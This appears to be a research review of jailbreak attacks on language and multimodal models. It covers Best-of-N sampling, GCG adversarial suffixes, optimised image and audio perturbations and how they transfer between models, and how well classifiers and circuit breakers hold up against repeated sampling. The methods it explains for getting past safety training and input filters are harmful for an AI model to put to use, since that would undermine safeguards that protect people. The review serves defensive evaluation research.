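Best-of-N can reasonably be called universal in the weak sense, because the same loop worked in text, images and audio on every model tested. Adapting it to a new modality also took little work. Hughes and colleagues say they did minimal optimisation when choosing the augmentations.

The loop also combines well with other attacks. When the researchers put wording meant to work on many requests in front of each request and then ran Best-of-N, the final ASR rose from 86% to 97% on GPT-4o in text, from 32% to 70% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in images, and from 59% to 87% on Gemini 1.5 Pro in audio.

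The opposite reading is that Best-of-N succeeds because it doesn't need a universal augmentation. With enough tries, it can find a variation that works for each request even if no variation works for all of them. Best-of-N carries over to a new modality without a new design, but it has to search again for every request, and the variation it finds for one is of little use for the next, as in the toy table.

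The evidence fits the second reading better, but the number of attempts doesn't fully explain the results. In text, images and audio alike, distorted versions of a request got through more often than plain repetition of the ordinary version. One plausible explanation is that safety training covers the usual form of a request better than distorted versions of it, whatever the modality. The three modalities would then share a kind of weakness, though the distortions that work would differ for each request and each model. An attacker who samples at random doesn't need to know in advance which ones work.

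### Repeated sampling against later safeguards

If the gaps are scattered, a developer can try to close them with further training or put a separate check in front of the model. Both help, but how much depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes.

Among training-based defenses, circuit breakers held Best-of-N to an ASR of 52% in 2024, compared with 94% on the similar Llama 3.1 8B without them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports much stronger results. After 7,200 attempts per request, its training method cut the ASR from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. Rival methods did about as well or slightly better on Gemma, at 8% to 12%. These are small, old models, and the result doesn't show that the same training would protect a large model without making it less useful.

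The attack initially had a 5% success rate against Cygnet, a commercial system from GraySwan that adds undisclosed defences to circuit breakers. The rate rose to 67% when Hughes and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Cygnet often cut its answers short, but only after producing something harmful.

An obvious defence is to undo the augmentation before the input reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues tried this by standardising characters, capitals and spacing, but 100 random versions of a request were still 100 different strings afterwards, so the attacker had just as many different inputs to try.

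Another option is to have a second model judge each input. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly evaluate prompts for danger and for signs of a jailbreak attempt. The evaluator blocked all the successful prompts from the original Best-of-N experiments and 99.8% of those from their own replication. Small evaluators did nearly as well as large ones, so a model that can be tricked into answering a scrambled request can still recognise it as dangerous when that is its only task.

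However, those prompts had succeeded against models without the evaluator. An attacker facing both would keep sampling until a prompt got past both. Zhang and colleagues tested this, again with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. Llama Guard 3 reduced the number of requests that Best-of-N broke on Llama 3.1 8B from 89 to 16. SAGE, a defence in which the model assesses a request before answering it, reduced the number to 3. WildGuard, another classifier, let through at least one version of each of 93 requests, even with the standardisation step in front of it, and the attack still broke 88% as many requests as it did with no defence.

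The share of attempts a defence blocks can be a poor guide to how many requests it protects. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack that disguises the request more deeply and sends the same disguised version every time. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of those attempts and Llama Guard 3 stopped 95.6%, so an attempt was about twenty times as likely to get past Llama Guard 3. Yet the attack succeeded on 12 requests with SAGE and 10 with Llama Guard 3.

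Out of 10,000 attempts, SAGE let through about 20 successful attacks, spread over 12 requests, while Llama Guard 3 let through about 440, concentrated on 10 requests. SAGE has the model produce its verdict and its answer in a single output, so each repetition is another chance for the verdict to be wrong. If a separate classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, repeating that input can't change the verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend screening with a separate, deterministic call, although they didn't measure its cost or how many harmless requests it would block.

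An attacker can still get past a fixed verdict by varying the input. When the researchers also varied the wording inside the disguise, the number of requests that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard 3 in place rose from 13 to 57.

Checking the output has an advantage here, because the answer is usually in plain language even when the request is garbled. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system that has classifiers on both inputs and outputs. On prompts sampled from human attempts to break it, the ASR was 14% with refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier, and 0.5% once an output classifier was added. These rates are for a fixed set of prompts and can't be converted into a rate for repeated sampling. If every attempt at every request had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts at a request would succeed at least once 39% of the time.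 If the 0.5% came instead from a few prompts that always work, more attempts with the other prompts would gain nothing.

Grading becomes more important as defences improve, because over a long run of attempts an automated judge has many chances to mistake a useless answer for a harmful one. In tests on a small Qwen model in *Escaping Alignment*, human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the successes that one judge flagged, and with 79% of those that a stricter judge flagged. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reviewing flagged answers by hand, but few later studies have done so at the same scale.

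No one seems to have published a test of plain Best-of-N against 2026 frontier models with their full safeguards in place. FAR.AI's July 2026 test doesn't provide this evidence, because it was a search for universal jailbreaks, and Best-of-N can succeed without finding one.

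## Do attacks optimised on one model work on others?

Best-of-N has to search on the model it attacks, which can take thousands of harmful requests that the developer might notice. If an attack transfers, the attacker can instead search in private on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and send only the finished attack to the target. Researchers showed in 2023 that this can work with text, but it almost never worked when others tried it with images a year later on more than 40 models.

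### Text suffixes that worked on closed models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for adversarial suffixes, short strings of tokens that an attacker adds after a harmful request without changing the request itself. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for a suffix s that minimises

−log p(y | x, s)

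where x is the request and y is an opening phrase that agrees to it. The idea is that a model that has begun to comply will usually carry on. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't change a token slightly, because each position holds one token or another. GCG therefore uses gradients only to shortlist replacements, then tests them on the model.

To make a suffix universal, the researchers optimised it on 25 requests at once. They then tested it on 100 new requests to the same model. A suffix made on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, succeeded on 98% of them, and one made on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on 84%. So optimised text, like optimised audio, can work on most requests to the model it was made on.

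To make suffixes transferable, they optimised each one on several models at once. They used two sizes of Vicuna for the first two suffixes, and added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot, for the third. They then tested the suffixes on 388 new requests to five commercial models of the time. The table gives the ASR on each model. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if it worked with any of the three suffixes or with a fourth made by joining them together.

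| Target | No suffix | Better Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the last column, sometimes with the slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that appear elsewhere in the paper. But that column corresponds to the bottom row of the toy table, and no single short suffix worked on more than half the requests to any of these models. The long suffix reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 often failed to interpret the input and replied with a request for clarification. The PaLM 2 figures are also generous, since the researchers took eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was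 harmful.

Even so, the attack did transfer, since these models almost never answered the plain requests and the researchers hadn't used any of their weights. Suffixes that failed may also have weakened the models' refusals. One researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them answered.

Transfer depended heavily on the choice of source models. Adding Guanaco raised the ASR on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, but almost no attacks worked on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes did well on the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, part of their success comes from the similarity between source and target, and is weaker evidence that suffixes transfer between language models in general. They also found that too much optimisation could reduce transfer. In their run on four models, the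 ASR on other models rose during the first half and then began to fall, although the suffix was still improving slightly on the source models.

### The same method on other open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models, which they grouped by how developers had taught them to refuse. Some had only learned to imitate example conversations. Llama 2 Chat, Gemma and Starling had also had preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that people or other models rate more highly.

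The researchers made three new suffixes on each of the three combinations of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used to make them, which should have made success easier. The suffixes worked to some extent on two models without preference optimisation, MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling, the average rise in ASR was zero. Since the researchers counted any fall as zero, none of the suffixes raised ASR on these models.

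Suffixes made on Vicuna might be too weak for preference-optimised models, so Meade and colleagues also made some on those models. These didn't transfer consistently either. Suffixes made on the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa.

This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the suffixes barely worked on the models they were optimised on. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, suffixes optimised on that model raised the ASR by an average of only 4 points, which left little effect to transfer. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and some searches had not converged by then. They also used a more varied set of requests than Zou and colleagues, and graded answers with Llama Guard instead of checking for refusal phrases. All of these choices could lower the ASR.

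Preference optimisation can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 was trained with it too. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They say their results don't contradict the earlier ones and that transferable suffixes for well-aligned models may exist. They object to the word "universal" because most GCG runs on these models don't produce a good suffix, and a suffix from one set of source models usually doesn't work on most others.

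They also found that a model can reliably refuse plain harmful requests and still be easy to attack, including with suffixes optimised on other models. They trained one model to imitate Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. Across five sets of plain harmful requests, it gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. But GCG broke the imitation within a few steps, while the original was much harder to break. Suffixes from other models also often worked on Saferpaca-7B, which had given harmful answers to only 2.1% of the plain requests.

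### Text transfer in later work

The most recent figures come from prompt injection, a slightly different kind of attack in which the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took GCG suffixes made on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven other models. It counted only cases where the suffix had worked on Qwen3-4B, which avoids the problem with the Llama 2 result above.

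About 22% to 36% of these attacks still worked within the Qwen family, but fewer than 2% worked on each of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes optimised on many tasks and 1.9% for those optimised on one. Jailbreak success rates could differ, because an injected instruction need not ask for anything the model is trained to refuse. These suffixes were also optimised on only one source model, whereas the most successful ones in 2023 were optimised on four.

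Transfer between closely related models is regular enough to predict. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat. A simple classifier, given the original model's internal representation of a jailbreak, could predict with about 75% accuracy whether the jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned model that the classifier had never seen. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) links transfer between models in general to how similarly they represent their inputs. It also warns that weak automated judges greatly inflate the measured rate of transfer.

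The direction of transfer also matters. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on the less strongly aligned Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama. A suffix can even work better on a new model than on its source. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG had an attack success rate of 9% on Llama 2, its source model, and 17% when transferred to GPT-4. The paper takes this as a sign of fundamental weaknesses that models share. A simpler reading is that Llama 2 was the harder target, especially as Zou and colleagues had found that GPT-4 answered 8% of their requests without any attack.

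### Images optimised on one model, then on eight

Researchers had good reason to expect image attacks to transfer between models, because text suffixes had transferred, and so had the faint patterns that fool image classifiers. In a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Schaeffer and colleagues tested image attacks on more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 that they built by pairing six language models with three kinds of image encoder.

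These attacks leave the request as ordinary text and add an image. The researchers adjusted the image's pixels to make a set of harmful answers as likely as possible across all the training requests and attacked models at once. They repeated this with three sets of requests, the largest with 48,000 training examples on 51 harmful topics.

The percentages in this study are ratings by Claude 3 Opus rather than ASRs. The researchers rescaled them from a range of 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the attacker). Models that nobody had attacked still scored about 15% in one experiment and 30% in another. The researchers also tried Llama Guard 2 and HarmBench's classifier as judges, but rejected them because their judgements often differed from the researchers' own.

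The first experiment optimised images on 30 models, one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, and did so about equally fast whether or not the underlying language model had had safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared an image encoder or a language model with the original. Starting the optimisation from a photograph rather than random noise made no difference.

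The attacks failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder. Builders usually leave the encoder unchanged when they train the rest of the model, so two such models should get the same vectors from the same image. The attack must then depend on what each model does with those vectors.

In the second experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues chose three groups of eight models and optimised one image for each group. An image that has to work on eight models at once might need to exploit something they have in common, much as adding Guanaco had helped the text suffixes. Each image broke all eight models in its group, including on requests that weren't in the training set, but failed on every model outside the group.

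These images were therefore universal across requests, and even across the eight models they were optimised on, but they did not transfer to other models. Breaking all eight models took about as many optimisation steps as breaking one, which suggests that the images did not exploit a flaw the models share. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that an image has so many adjustable pixels that it can separately meet the conditions for breaking each of the eight models.

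### Images on nearly identical models

Next, the researchers looked for pairs of models similar enough for transfer to work. They tested four that started with the same encoder, language model and randomly initialised projector. The first was trained on one dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus extra data. An image optimised on the first model scored about 87.5% on that model. On the other three, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, the clearest transfer from a single model in the study.

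They then made an attack image using a model that had trained for one epoch (one full pass through the data) and tried it on later versions of the same model. The effect was strongest after another quarter or half of an epoch, then weakened. By the third epoch, ordinary training on the same data had removed most of the effect, and the score was about 40%, compared with 30% with no attack.

In a third pair, the two models began with the same components, but only one went through the optional first stage of training the projector alone. An image optimised on the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model. The extra stage amounts to starting the joint training with a different projector, so Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that how image information enters the language model is critical for transfer.

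In the last experiment, they picked one of the nine models from these tests as the target and optimised images on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved as they attacked more models, and with eight the score came close to its maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception, as even images optimised on all eight others did not transfer to it.

Attacks optimised on eight varied models didn't transfer to the target, but transfer was almost complete when the eight models were near-copies of it. Transfer depends on how closely the attacked models resemble the target, but Schaeffer and colleagues have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". The one-stage and two-stage models are also highly similar by any ordinary description, so a person couldn't have predicted from a list of components which pairs of models attacks would transfer between.

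An outsider doesn't have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model. The risk is greater for a company that builds its product by lightly retraining an open vision-language model, because an attacker can download the same model and retrain several versions of it. The study didn't test this situation, but its final experiment was similar.

### How much the image failures rule out

*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024), an earlier paper, reported more success. Niu and colleagues optimised images on three versions of an open model called MiniGPT-4 and reported that they worked on four other models. Schaeffer and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ, but suggest several possible reasons. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense would count. They also didn't report how often the target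 models answered without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated one of the paper's examples of transfer on the same target without the image, the model wrote nearly the same harmful answer.

This is a problem for any claim of transfer to a weakly defended model, and the targets in Schaeffer and colleagues' own study were weakly defended too. Some of the language models had had safety training, but the builders of the main suite hadn't trained the finished vision-language models to refuse anything. That arguably strengthens the negative result, because the images mostly failed even on these weakly defended models, whereas in text, transferred suffixes worked best on the models with the lightest alignment.

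However, the researchers used one basic way of optimising images and say they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ones. They didn't target any commercial systems. They claim only that they mostly failed to find transferable image attacks despite serious efforts, not that such attacks are impossible. Some papers from 2025 and 2026 do report attacks that transfer to commercial models.

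### Text and images from the same model

The text and image studies used different models, requests and graders, so comparing their numbers directly is risky. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) made both kinds of attack on one model, Meta's Chameleon-7B, and tested them on the same targets. Chameleon was then the only open family of early-fusion models.

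Early fusion removes the separate projector that Schaeffer and colleagues suspected, but it makes attack images harder to optimise. Chameleon rounds each part of an image to the nearest entry in a fixed list of image tokens, and gradients can't pass through the rounding. Rando and colleagues therefore trained a small network to replace this step during optimisation. One version could output any vector, and the other only blends of the model's real tokens.

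They used up to 20 requests to make each universal attack and another 80 to test it. The table shows the ASR for attacks made with ten requests.

| Attack made on Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-7B | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Image, any vector | 72.5% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Image, token blends | 53.8% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Text suffix (GCG) | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

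On the model used to make them, the images worked on more new requests than the text suffix did. They had almost no effect on the other two models, adding only one successful request out of 80 on LLaVA-1.6. The text suffix worked on 33 of those 80 requests, even though LLaVA-1.6 has a different architecture and training.

The 72.5% is less impressive than it looks because Rando and colleagues measured it with the stand-in still in place. When they made a separate image for each request and then restored the real rounding step, the ASR of the any-vector images fell from 70% to zero. Such an image may fail even on an ordinary copy of its own model, so it was unlikely to transfer to others. The token-blend images are a fairer test of transfer because they kept an ASR of 47.5% after the same change. They also failed on the other models.

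The result for text is also less certain than one row suggests. A suffix made with one request reached 21.3% on LLaVA-1.6, but one made with 20 requests reached only 7.5%, slightly below the rate with no attack. Chameleon-30B was a difficult target for every attack because it refused 98.8% of the requests even with no attack, and Rando and colleagues found that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests as well. The comparison therefore depends heavily on one target and a few suffixes, but it does show that an early-fusion design doesn't by itself make image attacks transferable.

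Although the images didn't transfer to other models, a defence trained only on text also worked against image attacks. Rando and colleagues applied the defence, called circuit breakers, to Chameleon-7B and then optimised new attacks directly on the defended model, with a separate attack for each request. The ASR fell from 71.3% to 0% for token-blend images, from 70% to 3.8% for any-vector images, and from 63.8% to 10% for text suffixes. Part of the drop may reflect damage to the model, which often produced gibberish with the defence in place. But the defence worked at least as well against images as against text, which suggests that on this model both kinds of attack depend on some of the same internal processing.

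## Have later image and audio attacks transferred?

Some later attacks have transferred, but mostly to small open models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimised images almost never worked on models other than the ones they were made on. Several later papers claim to have solved this problem, and each gives a different cause for it. The most convincing attack is UltraBreak, whose image worked on open models from several families but made almost no difference on GPT-5. For audio, the evidence is about whether an attack transfers between requests to one model, and there is very little on transfer between models.

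### Fitting one image to several models

An image may fail to transfer because the attacker has fitted it too closely to one model. If so, an image optimised to work on several models at once should transfer better to new ones. Schaeffer and colleagues had tried this with groups of eight models, without success. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) tried it with four open models from different developers. For each model, they optimised one image on the other three and tested it on the one left out. They used Llama Guard to judge the answers without giving it the requests.

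An image made on three of the models had little effect on the fourth, except when the fourth was LLaVA-1.5. The ASR went from 1.9% with no attack to 2.3% on Phi-3.5-Vision, from 2.9% to 5.0% on Llama 3.2 Vision, and from 3.4% down to 2.6% on Qwen2-VL. On LLaVA-1.5, it rose from 18.5% to 31.4%. A second version of the attack, which aimed for more varied answers, had almost the same results.

The paper's claim of transfer therefore depends on LLaVA, which Rahmatullaev and colleagues describe as less well aligned than the other models. Even on LLaVA, the image did worse than the much simpler method of starting the model's answer with a stock phrase of agreement, which had an ASR of 45.3% without any image. A text suffix made with GCG had an ASR of between 24% and 40% on all four models.

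The choice of judge could also account for part of the rise on LLaVA. The researchers compared Llama Guard with a more expensive jury-style method on a set of existing attacks. The ASR on LLaVA was 28.9% with Llama Guard and 38.4% with the jury, while on Phi it was 16.1% with Llama Guard and 3.8% with the jury.

The images were universal across requests, working on up to 95.6% of them on the models they were made on, but they mostly failed on a new model. These results look much like the earlier negative ones.

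### Changing the text as well as the image

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, attribute failed transfer to attacking images and text separately. Because a vision-language model combines the two to interpret a request, they optimised an image and a short text suffix together. They made each pair on one of two small open models, LLaVA-7B or MiniGPT-v2-7B, using 25 harmful requests, and tested it on 100 other requests.

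They scored the answers in two ways. The first counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the second used GPT-4 to judge whether the answer fulfilled the request. The pair made on LLaVA-7B scored 99% on InstructBLIP-7B by the first method and 60% by the second.

As judged by GPT-4, that pair worked on between 40% and 73% of requests on ten other open models. But an image alone or a suffix alone often did nearly as well. On eight of the ten models, the pair beat the better of the two by only 2 to 7 points. The two larger gains, of 17 and 22 points, were on 13B models from the LLaVA family, which are related to the source model. The pair made on MiniGPT-v2-7B had larger gains, from 7 to 32 points, with the largest on CogVLM-17B.

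It's also unclear how much of the ASR is due to the attacks, because the transfer tables don't show how often the models answered the plain requests. On a model called mPLUG-Owl2, images and suffixes from both sources scored between 60% and 66% when used alone. These scores may be so similar because the model answered most of the requests even without an attack.

The best evidence for combining image and text comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested their attack with parts removed. On MiniGPT-v2, optimising only the suffix scored 25% and optimising only the image scored 15%, compared with 55% for optimising both. The two parts evidently help each other, although the image does little by itself.

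However, optimising an image and a suffix together isn't enough to make an attack transfer. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an older attack that does this. They optimised both on Qwen2-VL-7B, where the attack worked on 97.8% of the requests in one test set. On five other open models, its average ASR was 20.0%, about half the 40.6% for the same models with no attack.

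### Giving the optimiser less freedom

Cui and colleagues think earlier images failed to transfer for two reasons. The optimiser could set every pixel freely, so it found fragile patterns that affected only the source model. It also had to make the model produce one exact sequence of words, which ruled out other harmful answers and made good solutions hard to find. Their attack, UltraBreak, restricts the image to patterns that survive small changes and rewards answers with roughly the right meaning.

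They made one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and used it for every request and every target. They scored the results with HarmBench's classifier, which doesn't count vague answers as successes. On AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of harmful instructions, the average ASR on five other open models rose from 6.0% to 52.2%.

UltraBreak also changes the wording around the request, which could explain the rise even if the image had no effect. Cui and colleagues tested this on four of the five models by using the new wording alone.

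| Target | Plain request | New wording, no image | New wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the image added almost nothing, because the wording alone had already jailbroken the model. On the other three, most or all of the effect came from the image. GLM comes from a different developer than the source model, so the image's effect on it is transfer between model families. The fifth model, Kimi-VL, also comes from another family. Its ASR rose from 4.4% to 30.4%, but the paper doesn't separate the effects of the image and the wording for this model.

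Further tests support Cui and colleagues' explanation. The ASR on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 35.8% to 2.3% when they removed the restrictions on the image, and to 2.9% when they kept the restrictions but went back to demanding exact words. On another test set, the unrestricted image did better than UltraBreak on the source model and worse on all the other models, as you'd expect if it had overfit.

A separate grader, StrongREJECT, rated the AdvBench answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat, but only to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM. These averages include refusals, which partly explains the low scores.

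UltraBreak is the strongest counterexample to the earlier negative result. At least on small models, Schaeffer and colleagues were right not to rule out better attacks. Cui and colleagues found that transfer generally weakened as the target model got larger and improved with a larger source model.

### Using data about the target

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. It proposes that successful attack images form a connected region in the space of possible images, and that earlier attacks stopped at a single image in that region, which might not work on other models. The paper's attack searches the region for images that should also work on the target model.

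They train small classifiers on records of how each target responded to other jailbreak images, then use them to predict which new images will work. This makes the attack more practical for someone who can query the target, but a weaker test of transfer, because the attacker no longer relies on the source model alone.

They made images on Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, and used GPT-6 as the judge. The average ASR was 70.0% on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% on Gemma 3 12B, compared with about 5% for plain requests to each. FORCE, another attack, designed to stop images from relying on features specific to the source model, scored 66.1% and 74.6% in the same test. Removing either type of classifier from the new attack lowered its ASR to between 39% and 56%. The researchers didn't report results with both types removed, so we don't know how well the attack transfers when it uses no data about the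 target.

The researchers made each image in these tests for a particular request. They also made a universal image and tried it on 40 new requests. On average, it worked for 34 of them on the source model and 22 on InternVL3.5-8B.

They also report an ASR of 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep, an older attack that writes the request in the image as readable text. These would be the best results so far for an optimised image on leading commercial models, but there is a serious problem with the figures. The paper divides them into 13 categories of request. In 12 of the 13 categories on GPT-5.6, one formula gives the new attack's ASR:

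new attack's ASR = 12.92 + 1.6925 × FigStep's ASR

For illegal activity, for example, FigStep scored 4.51%, so the formula gives 20.55%, and the paper reports 20.56%. All 12 categories match to within 0.02 points, even though repeat runs of the two attacks had standard deviations of about 2 to 6 points. A different straight line fits 11 of the 13 categories on Gemini just as closely. For plain requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, the ASR in each of the 13 categories also almost exactly predicts the perplexity of the answers (a measure of how predictable their wording is).

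Separate, noisy measurements shouldn't line up like this. The cause could be a mistake in preparing the tables, but the pattern affects both the commercial results and some of the baselines. Until the researchers explain it or another group repeats the experiments, the paper is weak evidence that image attacks transfer.

### Results on commercial models

Other tests on commercial models have found much smaller effects. Wang and colleagues' image-suffix pair had an ASR in the low single digits on GPT-4o, even after the researchers put examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. Those examples helped a great deal on smaller models. On MiniCPM-V2.6, going from one example to three raised the pair's ASR from 40% to 88%. The same change raised the ASR of a plain GCG suffix from 21% to 69%, so the examples probably account for much of the pair's success.

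Cui and colleagues tested UltraBreak on five commercial models, using a milder set of requests to avoid being blocked by the providers. Among the small or older models, the ASR rose from 26% to 39% for GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6% to 16% for Claude 3 Haiku. The older attack that had transferred badly to open models did almost as well as UltraBreak on GPT-4.1-nano, at 38%.

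UltraBreak had no clear effect on the two stronger models. The ASR rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had about 50 requests, so the rise on GPT-5 may be a single extra answer. Cui and colleagues blame the difference in size between these models and the one they used to make the image, and say they didn't have the resources to make it with a larger model. That fits their results on open models, but commercial systems also have more safety training and sometimes separate filters, and we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

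Jailbreaks also differ from attacks that make a model describe an image wrongly, for example by adding an almost invisible pattern to it. Cui and colleagues treat these attacks as a separate line of research. One paper they cite claims, in its title, a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Such a result shows that an optimised image can affect a closed commercial model, but a model that describes an image wrongly can still refuse a harmful request.

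### Optimised sounds

An attacker can slightly change each value in a recording, just as they can with the pixels in an image. The earlier result from *AudioJailbreak* showed that an optimised sound can be universal across requests to Qwen-Audio. There is little evidence on whether such a sound also works on a different audio-language model.

*Con Instruction* (Geng, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works for both images and audio. It produces an image or sound whose representation inside the model resembles that of a written harmful request. The image or sound seems like noise to a person, but the model often responds as if it had received the request.

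The researchers tested audio only on Qwen-Audio. With no accompanying text, the sounds succeeded on 61.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 1.2% for the same requests in writing. Adding text that framed the request as hypothetical raised this to 76.2%. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers about 88% of the time. Each request was given five answers and counted as a success if any of them was harmful, so the figures would be lower with one attempt.

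Geng and colleagues use "universal" to describe their attack method. The attacker must make a new image or sound for each request, using the encoder and other input components of the target model, and no single perturbation works in both modalities. The method also needs parts of the target that commercial developers keep private, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

Their main experiments don't include transfer between models, but a test of defences suggests it would be difficult. On LLaVA-13B, adding enough random noise to the finished images cut the ASR from 81.3% to 5.9%. An image that stops working after a random change probably depends on a close match to one model's encoder. Models that share that encoder might still be vulnerable. The noise test covered only images, so sounds could behave differently.

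### What explains the gains?

The table compares the main results. The rates aren't directly comparable between rows, because the studies used different requests and judges.

| Attack | Made on | Tested on | Judge | ASR without attack → with attack | What is universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (Rahmatullaev and colleagues) | Three of four open models | The fourth | Llama Guard | Phi, Llama, Qwen: 2–3% → 2–5%; LLaVA: 19% → 31–32% | Requests, on the models used to make it |
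| Image and suffix (Wang and colleagues) | LLaVA-7B or MiniGPT-v2-7B | Ten other open models for each source | GPT-4 | Not given → 40–82% | Requests; models uncertain without a baseline |
| UltraBreak (Cui and colleagues) | Qwen2-VL-7B | Five other open models | HarmBench classifier | 6% → 52% on average | Requests, and partly models |
| Jailbreak Connectivity (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-8B, with data about the targets | InternVL3.5-8B, Gemma 3 12B | GPT-6 | 5% → 70% and 79%, from a paper with unexplained patterns in its data | Neither in this test; a separate image worked on 22 of 40 requests on InternVL |
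| Con Instruction, audio (Geng and colleagues) | Qwen-Audio | Qwen-Audio | GPT-4, best of five answers | 1% → 61% (no transfer) | The method, across images and audio |

None of these attacks used one perturbation in more than one modality. UltraBreak comes closest to being universal in the other two senses, since the same image worked on many requests and several models.

Similarity between the source and target models explains some of the transfer. Among the three models where the image clearly mattered, UltraBreak did best on Qwen-VL-Chat, which belongs to the same family as the source. The gains on GLM and Kimi were smaller but still substantial, so similarity can't explain all of the transfer.

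Loose success criteria and weak target models explain more of the other results. The joint attack looked far more successful when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success than when GPT-4 judged the answers. Rahmatullaev and colleagues found clear transfer only to LLaVA-1.5, which answered more harmful requests than the other models even without an attack. These criticisms don't apply to UltraBreak's results on Qwen2.5-VL and GLM, which almost never answered the AdvBench requests without an attack.

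Images may also transfer when they contain something that many models can read. UltraBreak's restrictions produced letter-like shapes in the image, while the image made without them had no visible structure. Cui and colleagues argue that these shapes help because developers train most vision-language models to read text in pictures. That is plausible, but they don't show that the models read the shapes as words or that the shapes caused the transfer.

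FigStep gives some indirect support to this idea. It uses readable text and needs no optimisation, although it does need a new image for each request. On one test set, its ASR averaged 66.5% across the five target models, close to UltraBreak's 71.1%, and it beat UltraBreak on Kimi and GLM. So a request written as readable text in an image can transfer about as well as the best optimised pattern. If UltraBreak works in a similar way, it is more like a text attack in picture form than like the invisible patterns that fool image classifiers.

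### Which results have other groups reproduced?

The negative result has held up best. Rahmatullaev and colleagues made images on three models and tested them on a fourth. In three of four cases, the images had little or no effect on the fourth model. Cui and colleagues then found that the older joint attack worked very well on its source model but, on average, did worse than no attack on the others. An older image-only attack they tested didn't transfer either, but this is weaker evidence because the image barely worked on its source model.

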